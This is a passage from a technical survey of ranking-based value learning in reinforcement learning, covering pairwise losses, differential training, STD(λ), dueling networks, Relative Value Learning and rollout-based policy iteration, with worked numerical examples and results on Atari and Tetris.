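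Σ_{i<j} (e_i − e_j)² = n Σ_i (e_i − ē)².

*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) proves a more general version for vectors in one line. Subtracting ē from every error leaves the differences unchanged. If we expand the squared differences and sum over all ordered pairs, the cross terms cancel because the centred errors sum to zero, and each squared centred error appears 2n times. This counts every unordered pair twice, so each appears n times in the sum over unordered pairs. For estimate A, the errors are −1, −0.1 and 0.1, with an average of −0.33. The squared centred errors sum to 0.687, and three times that is 2.06, as in the table.

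Zhu and colleagues state the identity in terms of averages, with the pairwise loss equal to the variance of the errors. Mean squared error is that variance plus the squared average error. Difference regression is therefore ordinary regression with the average error removed, and it takes about as much computation as ordinary regression. Lee and colleagues subtract the average error within each context, so their difference loss takes linear time to compute. This shortcut requires every pair to have equal weight, so it generally fails when pairs are weighted by gap.

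The logistic loss has no exact shortcut of this kind. The Plackett-Luce loss needs only a sort and one pass through the list. For a large network, though, the number of pairs may matter little, because the network scores each action once and the pairwise arithmetic uses only those n scores.

A more serious problem is that the pairs are not independent evidence. Three actions have three gaps between them, but the largest is the sum of the other two. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Lambert reports that shuffling these comparisons into the dataset as separate examples made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all the comparisons for a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers did not count six times as much as one with four.

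### What a low surrogate loss guarantees

A surrogate loss is useful only if reducing it also reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The classical guarantee is Bayes-consistency, which *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) defines to mean that minimising the surrogate over all measurable functions also minimises the target loss in the limit. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of function.

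*Ranking with Abstention* (2023) cites a proof by Uematsu and Lee that the pairwise hinge loss is inconsistent for bipartite ranking, which aims to score positive examples above negative ones. It also cites bounds by Gao and Zhou that hold for the logistic and exponential losses.

Noise in the comparisons can make the hinge loss tie actions that should be ordered, however much data there is. Suppose the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and favour action a over b 65% of the time and b over c 55% of the time. The model then implies that they favour a over c 69% of the time. For each pair on its own, the average hinge loss is lowest when the preferred action's score leads by exactly 1, but a's lead over c has to equal the sum of the other two leads. If all three pairs are equally common, the total loss is lowest when a leads both b and c by 1, which leaves b and c tied. The logistic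 loss is lowest at leads of 0.62 for a over b, 0.20 for b over c and 0.82 for a over c. The first two add up to the third, so the logistic loss recovers the full order.

Consistency over all functions guarantees little for a particular neural network. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for a broad class of models, no bound based only on how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum can guarantee a low ranking error on every dataset. Their proof uses a single pair of responses so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount. If that amount is 0.01, the best possible logistic loss is 0.688. A model that scores everything zero has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, yet it fails to rank the pair.

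This is a worst case, and it may be mild for value learning, because nearly identical actions often have similar true values and confusing them then does little harm. Mohri and Zhong show that a margin restores the guarantee, but a fixed margin forces an artificial difference between the scores of near-synonyms. They therefore scale the margin with the distance in meaning between the two responses.

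Ordinary regression also limits the ranking error. Lyu and colleagues study how to choose a design, such as a protein, using a fixed set of measurements. They pair near-optimal designs with clearly worse ones, where the true values in each pair differ by at least γ (here a gap, not the discount factor). A model that reverses the order of such a pair must be wrong by at least γ/2 on one of the two designs, so the probability of a reversed pair is at most 4/γ² times the sum of the mean squared errors in the two groups. With a gap of 8, that factor is 0.0625. With a gap of 0.5 it is 16, so a mean squared error of 0.03 in each group guarantees only that the model reverses at most 96% of the pairs.

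## Can value differences or rankings be learned by bootstrapping?

A pairwise loss needs a target for each pair. If none is given, the target has to come from rewards and the critic's own estimates of later states, as in TD learning. This works for value differences but not, in general, for rankings.

### Why order alone cannot be backed up

Suppose action a leads to state x₁ or x₂ with equal chance, action b leads to state y, and neither action earns an immediate reward. If x₁, y and x₂ are worth 10, 4 and 0, action a averages 5 and is better than b. If x₁ is worth 6 instead, action a averages only 3 and b is better. The order of the states is the same in both cases, so a method that learns only the order can't determine which action is better.

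Backing up a value means computing it from the values of the states that follow, by averaging over random outcomes and taking the maximum over actions. Applying a strictly increasing function to all the values never changes which one is largest, but it can change which of two averages is larger, unless the function only shifts and rescales the values. Rewards along the way cause a similar problem, because a rank can't be added to a reward.

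The exception is a problem with deterministic steps and a reward only at the end. Without discounting, each state is worth as much as the best final outcome the agent can reach from it, so the state can take that outcome's rank. With discounting, the length of the route matters too. At γ = 0.9, a final reward of 10 discounted over three steps is worth 7.29, while a reward of 9 discounted over one step is worth 8.1. So with discounting, the order of the final rewards is enough to rank the states only if all routes are equally long.

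Some researchers keep the order and give up the expected return. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), rewards are grades without magnitudes, so the agent can't add them up and instead stores how often it expects to receive each one. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes a planning method that prefers one action to another if its result is more often better than worse. This goal differs from maximising the expected return. If action a led to x₁ 60% of the time, the rule would choose a for both sets of values above, even though with values of 6, 4 and 0, a averages 3.6 and b is worth 4. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) extends work that Mitten began in 1974 and studies when an ordering has an optimal policy, without assuming an underlying reward function.

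### Two copies of one system

Differences can be backed up because both averaging and adding rewards preserve them. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state s is r(s) + γE[V(s′)], where r(s) is the expected reward for the next step. Subtracting the same equation for another state u gives

V(s) − V(u) = r(s) − r(u) + γE[V(s′) − V(u′)].

The right-hand side contains only rewards and another value difference, so a critic can bootstrap from it without knowing the absolute value of any state.

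Dimitri Bertsekas used this equation in 1997 in a method called differential training. As Weaver and Baxter describe it, two copies of the system run in step but evolve independently. A TD method treats the two current states as one compound state and the difference between their rewards as its reward. In the two-state system where ordinary TD learning reverses the policy, differential training with λ = 1 would settle at a weight of −0.8, which gives the correct value difference and keeps the optimal policy.

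However, differential training compares any two states that the copies occupy, including states that the agent never has to choose between. Weaver and Baxter built a system with three states, A, B and C, in which comparing such states does harm. The agent chooses between actions only in B, where one action leads to C with probability 0.9 and to A otherwise, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. Both A and C lead back to B, and the only reward is 1 for leaving C, so the agent should prefer C to A. The critic has one weight, which it multiplies by 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the weight must be positive to rank C above A.

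With γ = 0.5, the true values of A, B and C under the optimal policy are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.3. The two copies are in different states about 55% of the time. In 83% of those cases, one copy is in B and the other in C. These pairs dominate the loss, and the critic can rank C above B only with a negative weight. The best weight is about −0.35, which ranks A above C and makes the agent choose the wrong action. Only 8% of the pairs are between A and C, the two states whose ranking determines the agent's choice. Weaver and Baxter show that the weight has the wrong sign at every discount factor.

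### Comparing states that compete

STD(λ), Weaver and Baxter's own method, trains only on siblings, which are states that the agent could have reached from the same previous state. They restrict it to problems with at most two possible next states at each step. If the agent is in s_t and the sibling it didn't reach is u_t, the error for an update is

δ = r + γ[V(s_{t+1}) − V(u_{t+1})] − [V(s_t) − V(u_t)].

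With λ = 0, the update changes each weight in proportion to δ times the difference between the features of s_t and u_t. Larger values of λ also give credit to earlier pairs, as in TD(λ).

This looks like the equation for differential training, but it uses the agent's own reward r instead of a difference between two rewards. The agent follows only one path, so it never observes the sibling's reward. As a result, STD(λ) doesn't aim for the true difference in value. Take λ = 1 and two siblings i and j with values V(i) and V(j) under the observed policy. When the agent visits i, training pulls the critic's difference, its score for i minus its score for j, towards V(i). When the agent visits j, training pulls the same difference towards −V(j). If the agent goes to i with probability η when both are possible, the target is on average

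ηV(i) − (1 − η)V(j).

A policy that chooses at random has η = 0.5, so the target is half the true difference and has the right sign. Otherwise, the target depends on the policy. Suppose i is worth 10 and j is worth 9, a true difference of 1. If the policy goes to i 60% of the time, the target is 2.4, which has the right sign but is too large. If the policy goes to j 60% of the time, the target is −1.4, which has the wrong sign, so training reinforces the policy's mistaken preference for j.

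A policy that chooses the worse state more often can still give the target the correct sign. In the two-state system, the bad policy visits A 80% of the time, although A is worth 0.04 and B is worth 0.24. The target for A minus B is 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.24 = −0.016, which has the correct sign. Weaver and Baxter state that the sign is always right if the observed policy chooses the better state more often. This holds when values are positive, as in their examples, but not always when they are negative. With values of −1 and −1.5 and a policy that chooses the better state 90% of the time, the target for the better state minus the worse one is −0.9 + 0.15 = −0.75, which has the wrong sign.

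Differential training uses the correct value difference as its target but trains on the wrong mix of state pairs, while STD(λ) trains on the right pairs with a distorted target. Weaver and Baxter conjecture that an algorithm with limited memory can't, in general, get both the target and the pairs right from a single path. In their three-state example, STD(1) finds a weight of 1.14 at γ = 0.5, which gives the right policy. In the two-state system, they started STD(λ) from 0.88, the weight TD learning had reached, and it moved to about −0.98, which restores the optimal policy.

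They also tested STD(λ) on the acrobot, a simulated two-link robot that can apply torque only at its middle joint. Both learning methods were trained on the behavior of a hand-coded controller that chose between two torques. Its discounted reward was about 24.4, compared with about 0.4 for a controller that always made the opposite choice. The critic had a single feature, which was high for states that the hand-coded controller avoided, so its weight had to be negative to reproduce that controller. STD(1) converged to a weight of −394.1, but TD(1) converged to 13.4, which produced the opposite, worse controller.

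This is a narrow test, since the critic could represent only two policies and its feature was designed to point the wrong way. The scores that STD(λ) learns order the states usefully, but they can't serve as estimates of return. Because the feature lies between 0 and 1, the learned weight produces scores from −394 to 0, while the true values lie between 0 and 80.

### Separating the level from the advantages

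Another approach is to keep absolute state values for bootstrapping and learn the differences between actions separately. Baird (1993) proposed this in *Advantage Updating* for agents that act at very short intervals. In that setting, the values of actions in the same state are almost equal, while values may differ widely between states, so a small approximation error can hide the best action. The method stores a value for each state and an advantage for each action, which is how far the action falls short of the best one, divided by the length of the time step. A normalising update moves the highest advantage in each state towards zero, which keeps the state's overall value out of the advantages.

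Baird compared advantage updating with Q-learning on a noise-free control problem with one state variable and one control variable. With time steps of 0.03 or less, advantage updating always learned the policy in 216 steps. Q-learning needed 459 steps with a time step of 0.03 and about 35 million with a time step of 0.0000003, even though Baird had tuned its learning rate more carefully. In *Differential Eligibility Vectors for Advantage Updating and Gradient Methods*, Melo later adapted TD learning to put more weight on the relative values of actions.

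Doing without state values altogether is harder. Dayan and Singh, in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, point out that advantages don't appear to satisfy a Bellman equation of their own. If the policy is deterministic, the advantage of its chosen action is always zero, but this provides no information about the other actions. Loops through the state space can supply some of the missing information. With deterministic steps and no discounting, A(s,a) = r + V(s′) − V(s), so the state values cancel around a loop and the advantages must add up to the rewards. With discounting, the state values leave a remainder of −(1 − γ) times their sum around the loop, so their absolute level matters again. Dayan and Singh reach the same conclusion for continuous time.

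*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) brought the separation of state values and advantages to deep Q-learning. One branch of a dueling network outputs a state value and the other an advantage for each action, and the network adds them to get Q. The researchers reasoned that the choice of action matters only in some states, while bootstrapping needs a good state value in all of them.

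Adding the two branches doesn't uniquely determine the state value or the advantages. The thermostat's action values of 8, 7 and 3 could come from a state value of 0 and advantages of 8, 7 and 3, or from a state value of 100 and advantages of −92, −93 and −97. One solution is to subtract the highest advantage from each advantage, which gives a state value of 8 and advantages of 0, −1 and −5. Another is to subtract the average, which gives a state value of 6 and advantages of 2, 1 and −3. Both keep the actions in the same order, but Wang and colleagues used the average because it made training more stable.

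A dueling network is still an ordinary critic trained by pointwise regression, but it generalises differently across actions. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) derives the update for values stored in a table. With three actions, the update moves the chosen action's value by 5/3 of the learning rate times the TD error, and each of the other two by 2/3. One experience therefore changes the value of every action in the state, which helps when many actions have similar values. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a dueling network and an ordinary one learned equally fast with 5 actions, but the dueling network was faster with 10 or 20.

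The benefit for control is less consistent. In 2015, dueling networks contributed to a new best result on Atari games. Daley and colleagues compared dueling and ordinary DQN on five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per game, and found neither clearly better. Replacing the subtraction with a small penalty on the squared sizes of both branches beat both methods in all five games. *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning* (2023) directly bootstraps both the state value and the advantages, and reports better sample efficiency than Q-learning on 57 Atari games.

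### Relative Value Learning

In July 2026, Höftmann and colleagues returned to differences between states and applied the equation behind differential training to deep networks. Batches of stored experience replace Bertsekas's two copies of the system. The critic's network turns each of two states into a vector f(s), subtracts one vector from the other and takes a weighted sum:

Δ(s_i, s_j) = w · [f(s_i) − f(s_j)].

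There is no constant term, so the comparison is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the states reverses the sign and comparing a state with itself gives zero.

The formula is also the difference between two outputs of an ordinary critic, w · f(s_i) and w · f(s_j). The estimated gap from A to C therefore always equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Antisymmetry alone would not guarantee this. Höftmann and colleagues also tried nonlinear versions of the last step, which can break this equality, and saw no further improvement.

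Training repeatedly applies a pairwise Bellman operator, which replaces each estimated difference with

r(s_i) − r(s_j) + γE[Δ(s_i′, s_j′)],

where the two next states are drawn independently. For example, suppose one room is at 69°F, earns a reward of 1 and moves to 70°F, while another is at 63°F, earns 0 and moves to 65°F. If the critic puts 70°F above 65°F by 3, the target for 69°F over 63°F is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

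The convergence proof starts by applying the operator to any two antisymmetric functions and subtracting the results. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the expected difference between the functions at the next pair of states. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so each update shrinks the largest disagreement between the functions to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single function. The true value differences satisfy the equation, so they are that function.

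The proof assumes a fixed policy and exact updates to every pair. It doesn't cover a neural network that can't represent all the differences. Relative Value Learning also draws most of its pairs at random from the batch, so it can train on comparisons of states the agent never chooses between, as differential training does in the three-state example. A large network makes this failure less likely. In the main experiments, the second state in a pair had a 33% chance of coming from the same episode as the first. Changing this probability had little effect, except that scores fell slightly when it was large.

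Away from the ends of episodes, this critic's error for each pair is the difference between two ordinary TD errors. By the centring identity in the previous section, the squared loss over all pairs is therefore proportional to the variance of the TD errors in the batch. This makes Relative Value Learning close to ordinary TD learning with the average error removed. Höftmann and colleagues list as a limitation that the computation for pairwise training grows with the square of the batch size, but using the identity would avoid most of that computation.

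#### When one episode ends

A terminal state has a value of zero, so if s_i′ is terminal and s_j′ is not, the target includes the difference 0 − V(s_j′). Computing this requires the value of a single state, which the critic doesn't have. Höftmann and colleagues add and subtract V(s_i) to get Δ(s_i, s_j′) − V(s_i), then replace V(s_i) with the observed reward r_i. If both next states are terminal, they set the difference to zero.

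The replacement is exact on average if the episode always ends after s_i. If it might have continued, r_i leaves out the later rewards that V(s_i) includes. Suppose the agent always receives a reward of 1 in s_i, after which the episode ends half the time and otherwise continues to a state worth 9. With γ = 0.9, the true value of s_i is 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. Whenever the episode ends, the method uses 1 instead. This makes the target for s_i too high, and the error feeds back into later targets. If all other values were correct and only s_i could end an episode, the critic would settle on 8.36 for s_i instead of 5.05.

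This error can also occur in a deterministic game, because the state value averages over the policy's actions. It happens if one action ends the episode, another doesn't, and the policy sometimes takes each. The paper derives the replacement from a single observed transition and does not measure the size of the resulting bias.

#### Recovering advantages

Höftmann and colleagues used their critic in PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which sums the TD errors along a stretch of experience (a rollout), multiplying the error l steps ahead by (γλ)^l. Computing TD errors requires state values, so Relative Value Learning gives the first state of the rollout a value of zero and every other state a value equal to its estimated difference from the first.

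If the first state's true value is C, every value is too low by C. Each TD error contains γV(s′) − V(s), so it is too high by (1 − γ)C. Discounting left the same remainder in the loops above. In the paper's example, with γ = 0.9, λ = 0.8 and C = 2, the first TD error rises from 1.70 to 1.90 and the first advantage from 4.73 to 5.35. With the Atari settings, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an advantage early in a long rollout can be too high by about 0.17C.

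If every state in the rollout shifts by the same amount, this error only adds noise to the policy gradient, like any offset that doesn't depend on the action. But if an episode ends and the terminal state keeps its value of zero, the last TD error is too high by the full C. Actions that end the episode would then look better than they should, which biases the gradient.

Both problems are smaller when C is small. Höftmann and colleagues reduce C with a step they call trajectory ranking, although it uses the sizes of the gaps between states as well as their order. They compare the starting states of all episodes and rollouts in the batch, average each one's estimated lead over the others, and shift these averages so that the lowest is zero. If three starting states are worth 12, 9 and 4, they receive 8, 5 and 0. Every value in the batch is then too low by 4, whereas without this step the three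 rollouts would be off by 12, 9 and 4. The agent needed this step in most of the games where the researchers tested it with and without the step, but in some it did about as well without it.

#### Results on Atari

The researchers trained the agent on 49 Atari games, with 10 runs of 40 million frames per game, using the same settings throughout. PPO with the relative critic had a higher average score than standard PPO on 30 games. It also beat Direct Advantage Estimation, which learns advantages without first learning state values, on 37 games.

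The relative critic's 30 wins are weak evidence of an overall improvement, because it would win at least 30 of 49 games about 8% of the time if each were a coin toss. Some games showed large differences in each direction. The relative critic scored 43,346 on Road Runner, against 25,076 for standard PPO, and 19.5 on Robotank, against 5.5. But it scored only 1,226 on Centipede, against 4,386 for PPO, and 16.8 on Pong, against PPO's almost perfect 20.7. A critic can therefore bootstrap from differences and do about as well as a standard one on this benchmark, but the experiments don't show why this helps in some games and hurts in others. They also cover only PPO and games with discrete actions.

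### Combining TD learning with a ranking loss

The usual way to use order in a bootstrapped critic is to add a ranking term to the TD loss:

total loss = TD loss + β × ranking loss,

where β sets the weight of the ranking term. The TD term keeps the scores in units of reward, so that the critic can add rewards to them and average over random outcomes. The ranking term puts pressure on the within-state ordering, including actions that rarely or never appear in the data.

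That order must come from something other than the critic's current scores, or it adds no information. Weaver and Baxter mention an early example by Paul Utgoff and Jeffery Clouse, who combined a training phase that used an expert's preferences between states with a phase of ordinary TD updates. *RankQ* puts a ranking term and a TD term into one loss, and ranks actions by how heavily it has altered them from a successful one.

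The TD loss and the ranking loss can conflict even when the order is right. Suppose the TD targets for high and low are 8 and 7, the TD loss is the sum of the two squared errors, and the ranking loss is logistic with β = 1. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so the total loss is lowest at scores of about 8.11 and 6.89. Bootstrapping then carries the extra 0.11 into the targets for earlier states. If every state added the same error, the best action's score would end up too high by 0.11/(1 − γ), or about 1.1 at γ = 0.9. A hinge loss with a margin below 1 would avoid this, because it is zero when the scores match the TD targets.

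If the supplied order is wrong, β determines whether the learned scores follow that order or the TD targets. Suppose the label ranks low above high. With β = 1, the scores become about 7.7 for high and 7.3 for low, so the gap shrinks but the order still matches the TD targets. With β = 4, they become about 7.25 and 7.75, and the agent chooses low.

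## Can a policy be improved by comparing simulated rollouts?

A simulator can rank actions without a learned critic. If it can restart from any chosen state, the agent can try each action there, follow its current policy afterwards and compare the returns. Each such simulated run is a rollout. Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers* (2003), used rollouts to train a policy with no value function at all. Their method is a form of approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and moving to the actions that did best in the evaluation. Each round has four steps:

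1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, run K rollouts for every action and average the discounted returns.
3. If a statistical test shows that one action is better than all the others, label the state with that action.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the state. The classifier is the next policy, and it also chooses actions in states outside the sample.

The averages estimate action values under the current policy. An action can therefore get a low estimate just because the current policy acts badly after it, and a later round has to correct this. If every label is right and the classifier generalises perfectly, the rounds converge to the optimal policy. With an imperfect classifier, a round can make the policy worse.

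Lagoudakis and Parr's program learned to balance a simulated pendulum in one or two rounds, using about 200 states. Learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target 1 km away took about 5,000 states when they sampled uniformly, but only 1,000 when they sampled states that the new policy was likely to visit.

### How many rollouts a gap needs

Suppose the thermostat's true action values at 65°F are again 8 for high, 7 for low and 3 for off, and that each return has roughly normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. With one rollout per action, low gets a higher return than high 36% of the time. With ten, low still has the higher average return 13% of the time. To reduce the chance of ranking two actions in the wrong order to 5%, the number of rollouts per action, K, must be about 2(1.645σ/g)², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and g is the gap between the actions' true values.

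Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, use a stopping rule that assumes only that the returns are bounded. After c rollouts of each action, it accepts the leading action if its observed lead over the second is at least

√(w² ln((n − 1)/δ) / 2c),

where n is the number of actions, δ is the allowed chance of error and w is the width of the range that the difference between two returns can take. The thermostat's returns lie between 0 and 10, so their difference lies between −10 and 10 and w is 20. The table compares two actions with a 5% chance of error, and assumes for the second rule that the observed lead equals the true gap.

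| Gap | Rollouts per action, normal noise | Rollouts per action, bounded returns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 38 |
| 1 | 22 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 2,397 |
| 0.1 | 2,165 | 59,915 |

Halving the gap in value between two actions quadruples the number of rollouts needed to tell them apart, so the states that need the most rollouts are those where a wrong choice matters least. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis found that the original method, which gives every state the same number of rollouts, spent most of its effort on such states. Their best variant prioritises states with a large observed gap or few rollouts so far, and stops sampling a state once it has a label. They tested it on the pendulum in 375 runs, counting one rollout of every action in a state as one sample. By 4,000 samples per run, it had found 180 successful policies, about six times as many as the original method.

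The error guarantee covers a single check at a number of rollouts fixed in advance, but the algorithm checks after every sample and stops at the first success, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. However, the labels did not have to be very reliable. On the mountain-car task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the method found good policies even with δ at 0.5.

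### Three ways to use the same rollouts

Suppose the average returns at 65°F are 7.6 for high, 7.3 for low and 3.1 for off, and only the two differences from off are statistically significant. The original approach requires a single best action, so it can't label this state. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues instead keep every significant pair, here high over off and low over off, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). Farahmand and colleagues use a third approach, which weights each mistake by the estimated value lost.

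| Training signal | What this state contributes |
|---|---|
| Best action only | nothing |
| All reliable pairs | high beats off, low beats off |
| Gap-weighted classification | choosing low costs 0.3, choosing off costs 4.5 |

Fürnkranz and colleagues replace the classifier with a label ranker, which maps a state to a ranking of all the actions, so that they can learn from pairs. They train a separate model for each pair of actions, so 3 actions require 3 models and 17 actions require 136. Each model splits one vote between its two actions, and the policy picks the action with the largest total.

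Gap-weighted classification looks for the policy π that minimises

(1/n) Σ_i [max_a Q̂(s_i,a) − Q̂(s_i,π(s_i))],

where s₁ to s_n are the sampled states and Q̂ is the estimated action value. The first term doesn't depend on π, so this is the same as maximising the average estimated value of the actions that π chooses. If Q̂ held the true optimal values and the sample contained states as often as π visits them, the loss would be the average one-step regret. By the formula of Wang, Blanchet and Glynn above, dividing it by 1 − γ would give the policy's whole regret. With values under the current policy, the same calculation gives the improvement over that policy.

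Unweighted accuracy has no such link to regret. Li, Bulitko and Greiner (2007), in *Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a buyer who chooses a car's engine condition, then its size, then its colour, and then resells it. The buyer may have to choose in any of seven states. A policy that is wrong only about the engine is 86% accurate but earns 30, while one that is right only about the engine is 14% accurate but earns 1,000, close to the optimum of 1,030.

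The weighted loss also reduces the need for significance tests. It is linear in the estimated values of the chosen actions, so independent errors in different states partly cancel when the policy has to treat those states alike. The errors don't cancel this way if the classifier is flexible enough to fit the noise in each state separately.

Farahmand and colleagues show when the weights matter, using a chain of 200 states with a reward of 1 in states 10–15 and 0.1 in states 180–190. They allowed only policies that take one action to the left of a single switch point and the other action to its right, but the optimal policy needs more than one switch point. Even with exact optimal action values, unweighted classification produced a poor policy because it matched the optimal action in a large region where the gaps between action values were small and got a smaller region with large gaps wrong.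 The gap-weighted method produced the best policy that the restriction allowed. When they removed the smaller reward, one switch point was enough for the optimal policy, and unweighted classification produced it too.

For problems with two actions, they also prove a bound on the loss from one round. With high probability, this loss is at most a constant times the loss of the best policy the classifier can represent, plus two error terms. The first term shrinks roughly as (log n)/n for a classifier of limited complexity. The second is proportional to e^(1+ζ), where e is the largest error in the estimated values and a larger ζ means fewer near-ties, as in Farahmand's earlier analysis. The bound on the final policy also grows with the mismatch between the sampled states and those the agent later visits, because a serious mistake in a rarely sampled state adds little to the training loss.

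### More actions, fewer clear winners

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the first two signals on the pendulum and mountain-car tasks. They divided the same range of forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions and ran each method ten times with each of 75 settings. A run succeeded if the policy balanced the pendulum for more than 1,000 steps or got the car out of the valley in fewer than 75 steps.

As the number of actions grew, the method that used only best actions reached a lower highest success rate, while the method that used all reliable pairs stayed at about the same level, for reasons shown in the table.

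| Task | States with a clear best action | States with at least one clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 3 actions | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum, 9 actions | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car, 3 actions | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car, 9 actions | 15% | 54% |

A third version used the label ranker but trained it only on pairs that included a clear best action. Its success rate also fell, so the gain came from the extra comparisons rather than the ranker. However, the baseline was stricter than Lagoudakis and Parr's method, which can still learn that some actions are bad in a state with no clear best action. The experiment also did not include gap-weighted classification, which uses every state.

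Comparing only two random actions per state also worked, but it took more simulation to reach the same success rate. With five actions, ten sets of rollouts give up to 20 comparisons if the agent tries every action in two states, but only 5 if it tries two actions in each of five states.

### Treatments without a numerical reward

The second case study by Fürnkranz and colleagues used a simulated cancer trial, in which an agent chooses one of four chemotherapy doses each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the risk of death rises with both tumour size and toxicity. An earlier reinforcement learning study of the same model needed four thresholds and eight utility scores to define a reward, including −60 for a patient's death.

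Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided these numbers by comparing whole courses of treatment. They ranked survival above death and treated two courses that both ended in death as incomparable. If the patient survived both, one course beat the other only if it had lower peak toxicity or a smaller final tumour and was no worse on the other measure. For each pair of doses in a state, they simulated ten pairs of courses and recorded a preference if a sign test was significant at the 0.1 level. In a one-sided test, this requires at least eight wins if all ten pairs are comparable.

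The experiment used 1,000 simulated patients for training and 200 new ones for testing. The learned policy had a lower death rate than a random policy and all four constant doses. It also achieved a combination of toxicity and tumour size that no random mixture of the constant doses could match. This shows that rollouts can train a useful policy without a numerical reward, but the baselines were weak, and the published comparison did not include the earlier agent with its hand-made reward. Counting wins also ignores how large each win is, as an unweighted ranking loss does.

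### Rollouts against learned values

The values the classifier needs can come from rollouts or from a learned value function. Farahmand and colleagues used both, which let them test the classifier and the rollouts separately.

In a simulated HIV treatment problem, the agent chose among the four combinations of two drug types. The baseline was fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits action values to bootstrapped targets, here with 30 decision trees. The new method estimated values the same way but added 30 more trees, trained with the gap-weighted loss, to represent the policy. This raised the return by up to 24%. Within each region of similar states, a policy tree picks the action with the highest total estimated value, which smooths out errors in single states. Performance fell below the baseline when the policy trees were too simple.

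In pole balancing, the gap-weighted classifier trained with learned values needed about 10,000 samples to match the performance that fitted Q-iteration reached with about 30,000. With values from rollouts alone, the classifier needed about 30 million. A rollout helps estimate the value of one action in one state, whereas a value function can use the same experience to estimate values in many similar states. The classifier helped in both problems, but rollouts were a very inefficient way to train it.

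### Tetris

In Tetris, however, classification with rollouts did far better than a method that only fitted values. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (2013), compared four methods:

- λ-policy iteration, which fits a value function and acts greedily on it.
- The cross-entropy method, which samples policy weights, plays games with each set and moves towards the best ones.
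- Direct policy iteration (DPI), which uses rollouts and a gap-weighted classifier.
- Classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI), which adds a learned value at the end of each rollout, so the rollouts can be shorter.

The scores are average numbers of lines removed, using nine hand-designed board features for the policies.

| Method | Small board (10 × 10) | Large board (10 × 20) |
|---|---|---|
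| λ-policy iteration | 400 | 2,500 |
| Cross-entropy | 3,000 | 20 million |
| DPI | 3,400 | 12 million |
| CBMPI | 4,300 | 21 million |

On the large board, CBMPI used 256 million simulated moves over eight rounds, while cross-entropy used 1.7 billion. Cross-entropy has to play new games to evaluate each candidate policy, but CBMPI can score any number of candidates on the same stored rollouts. CBMPI's best policy cleared an average of 51 million lines, compared with 36 million for the best earlier controller.

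Both classification methods worked best with one rollout per action, which left more of the budget for other states. On the small board, CBMPI did best with three-move rollouts, which allowed about 83,000 states per round. This fits the argument that a gap-weighted loss can average noise across states instead of removing it from each one.

Gabillon and colleagues suggest that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions. The results with the nine features support this, but the size of the advantage depends on the features used. With an older set of 22 features, cross-entropy and both classification methods reached only about 500 lines on the small board, against 350 for λ-policy iteration. On the large board, λ-policy iteration also had a much smaller simulation budget per round. The classification methods took their training states from games played by a strong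 existing controller, so they did not have to find useful positions.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, found the evidence about the features convincing but noted that it did not explain why the features suit value functions so badly. A neural network trained by TD learning later set a new record on the small board, so value learning in general was not the cause of the failure.

### Restarting from the same state

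All the rollout methods need a simulator that can return to the same state and try another action. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this a "strong prerequisite". Board games meet it, since a program can store a position and play from it again. *Deep Pepper* (2018), for instance, describes a chess program whose developers regard its training as an approximation of Farahmand and colleagues' method. Video games and physics simulators also meet the requirement if they can save their full internal state. So does text generation, because the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and a language model can continue the same text many times.

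A doctor can't give the same patient two treatments from the same starting point, a robot can rarely restore the physical world exactly, and a fixed dataset doesn't allow new rollouts. In such cases, a learned value function can still supply the classifier's labels, as in the HIV test, but its errors carry over to the labels. Simulating the missing outcomes can also introduce errors. The cancer policy, for example, was trained using a few equations for a generic tumour, so its order of doses is only as good as those equations.

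## How is ranking-based value learning related to learning from human preferences?

Researchers use the logistic loss both when comparisons are the only feedback and when they choose to convert numerical returns into rankings. Fürnkranz and colleagues did both in the work described in the previous section. In their cancer trial, comparisons were the only feedback because they did not want to assign a numerical value to a death. In the pendulum task, they had numerical returns and chose to convert them into rankings of actions.

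Ranking-based value learning and learning from human preferences use the same loss, but their labels carry different information. Noisy human judgements can reveal something about how far apart two options are in value, while labels made by sorting numbers record only the order. However, the rule that produces sorted labels is known, whereas learning from human preferences requires an assumption about how people judge.

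### From comparisons to a policy

Christiano and colleagues popularised the usual method of learning from comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). It has three stages:

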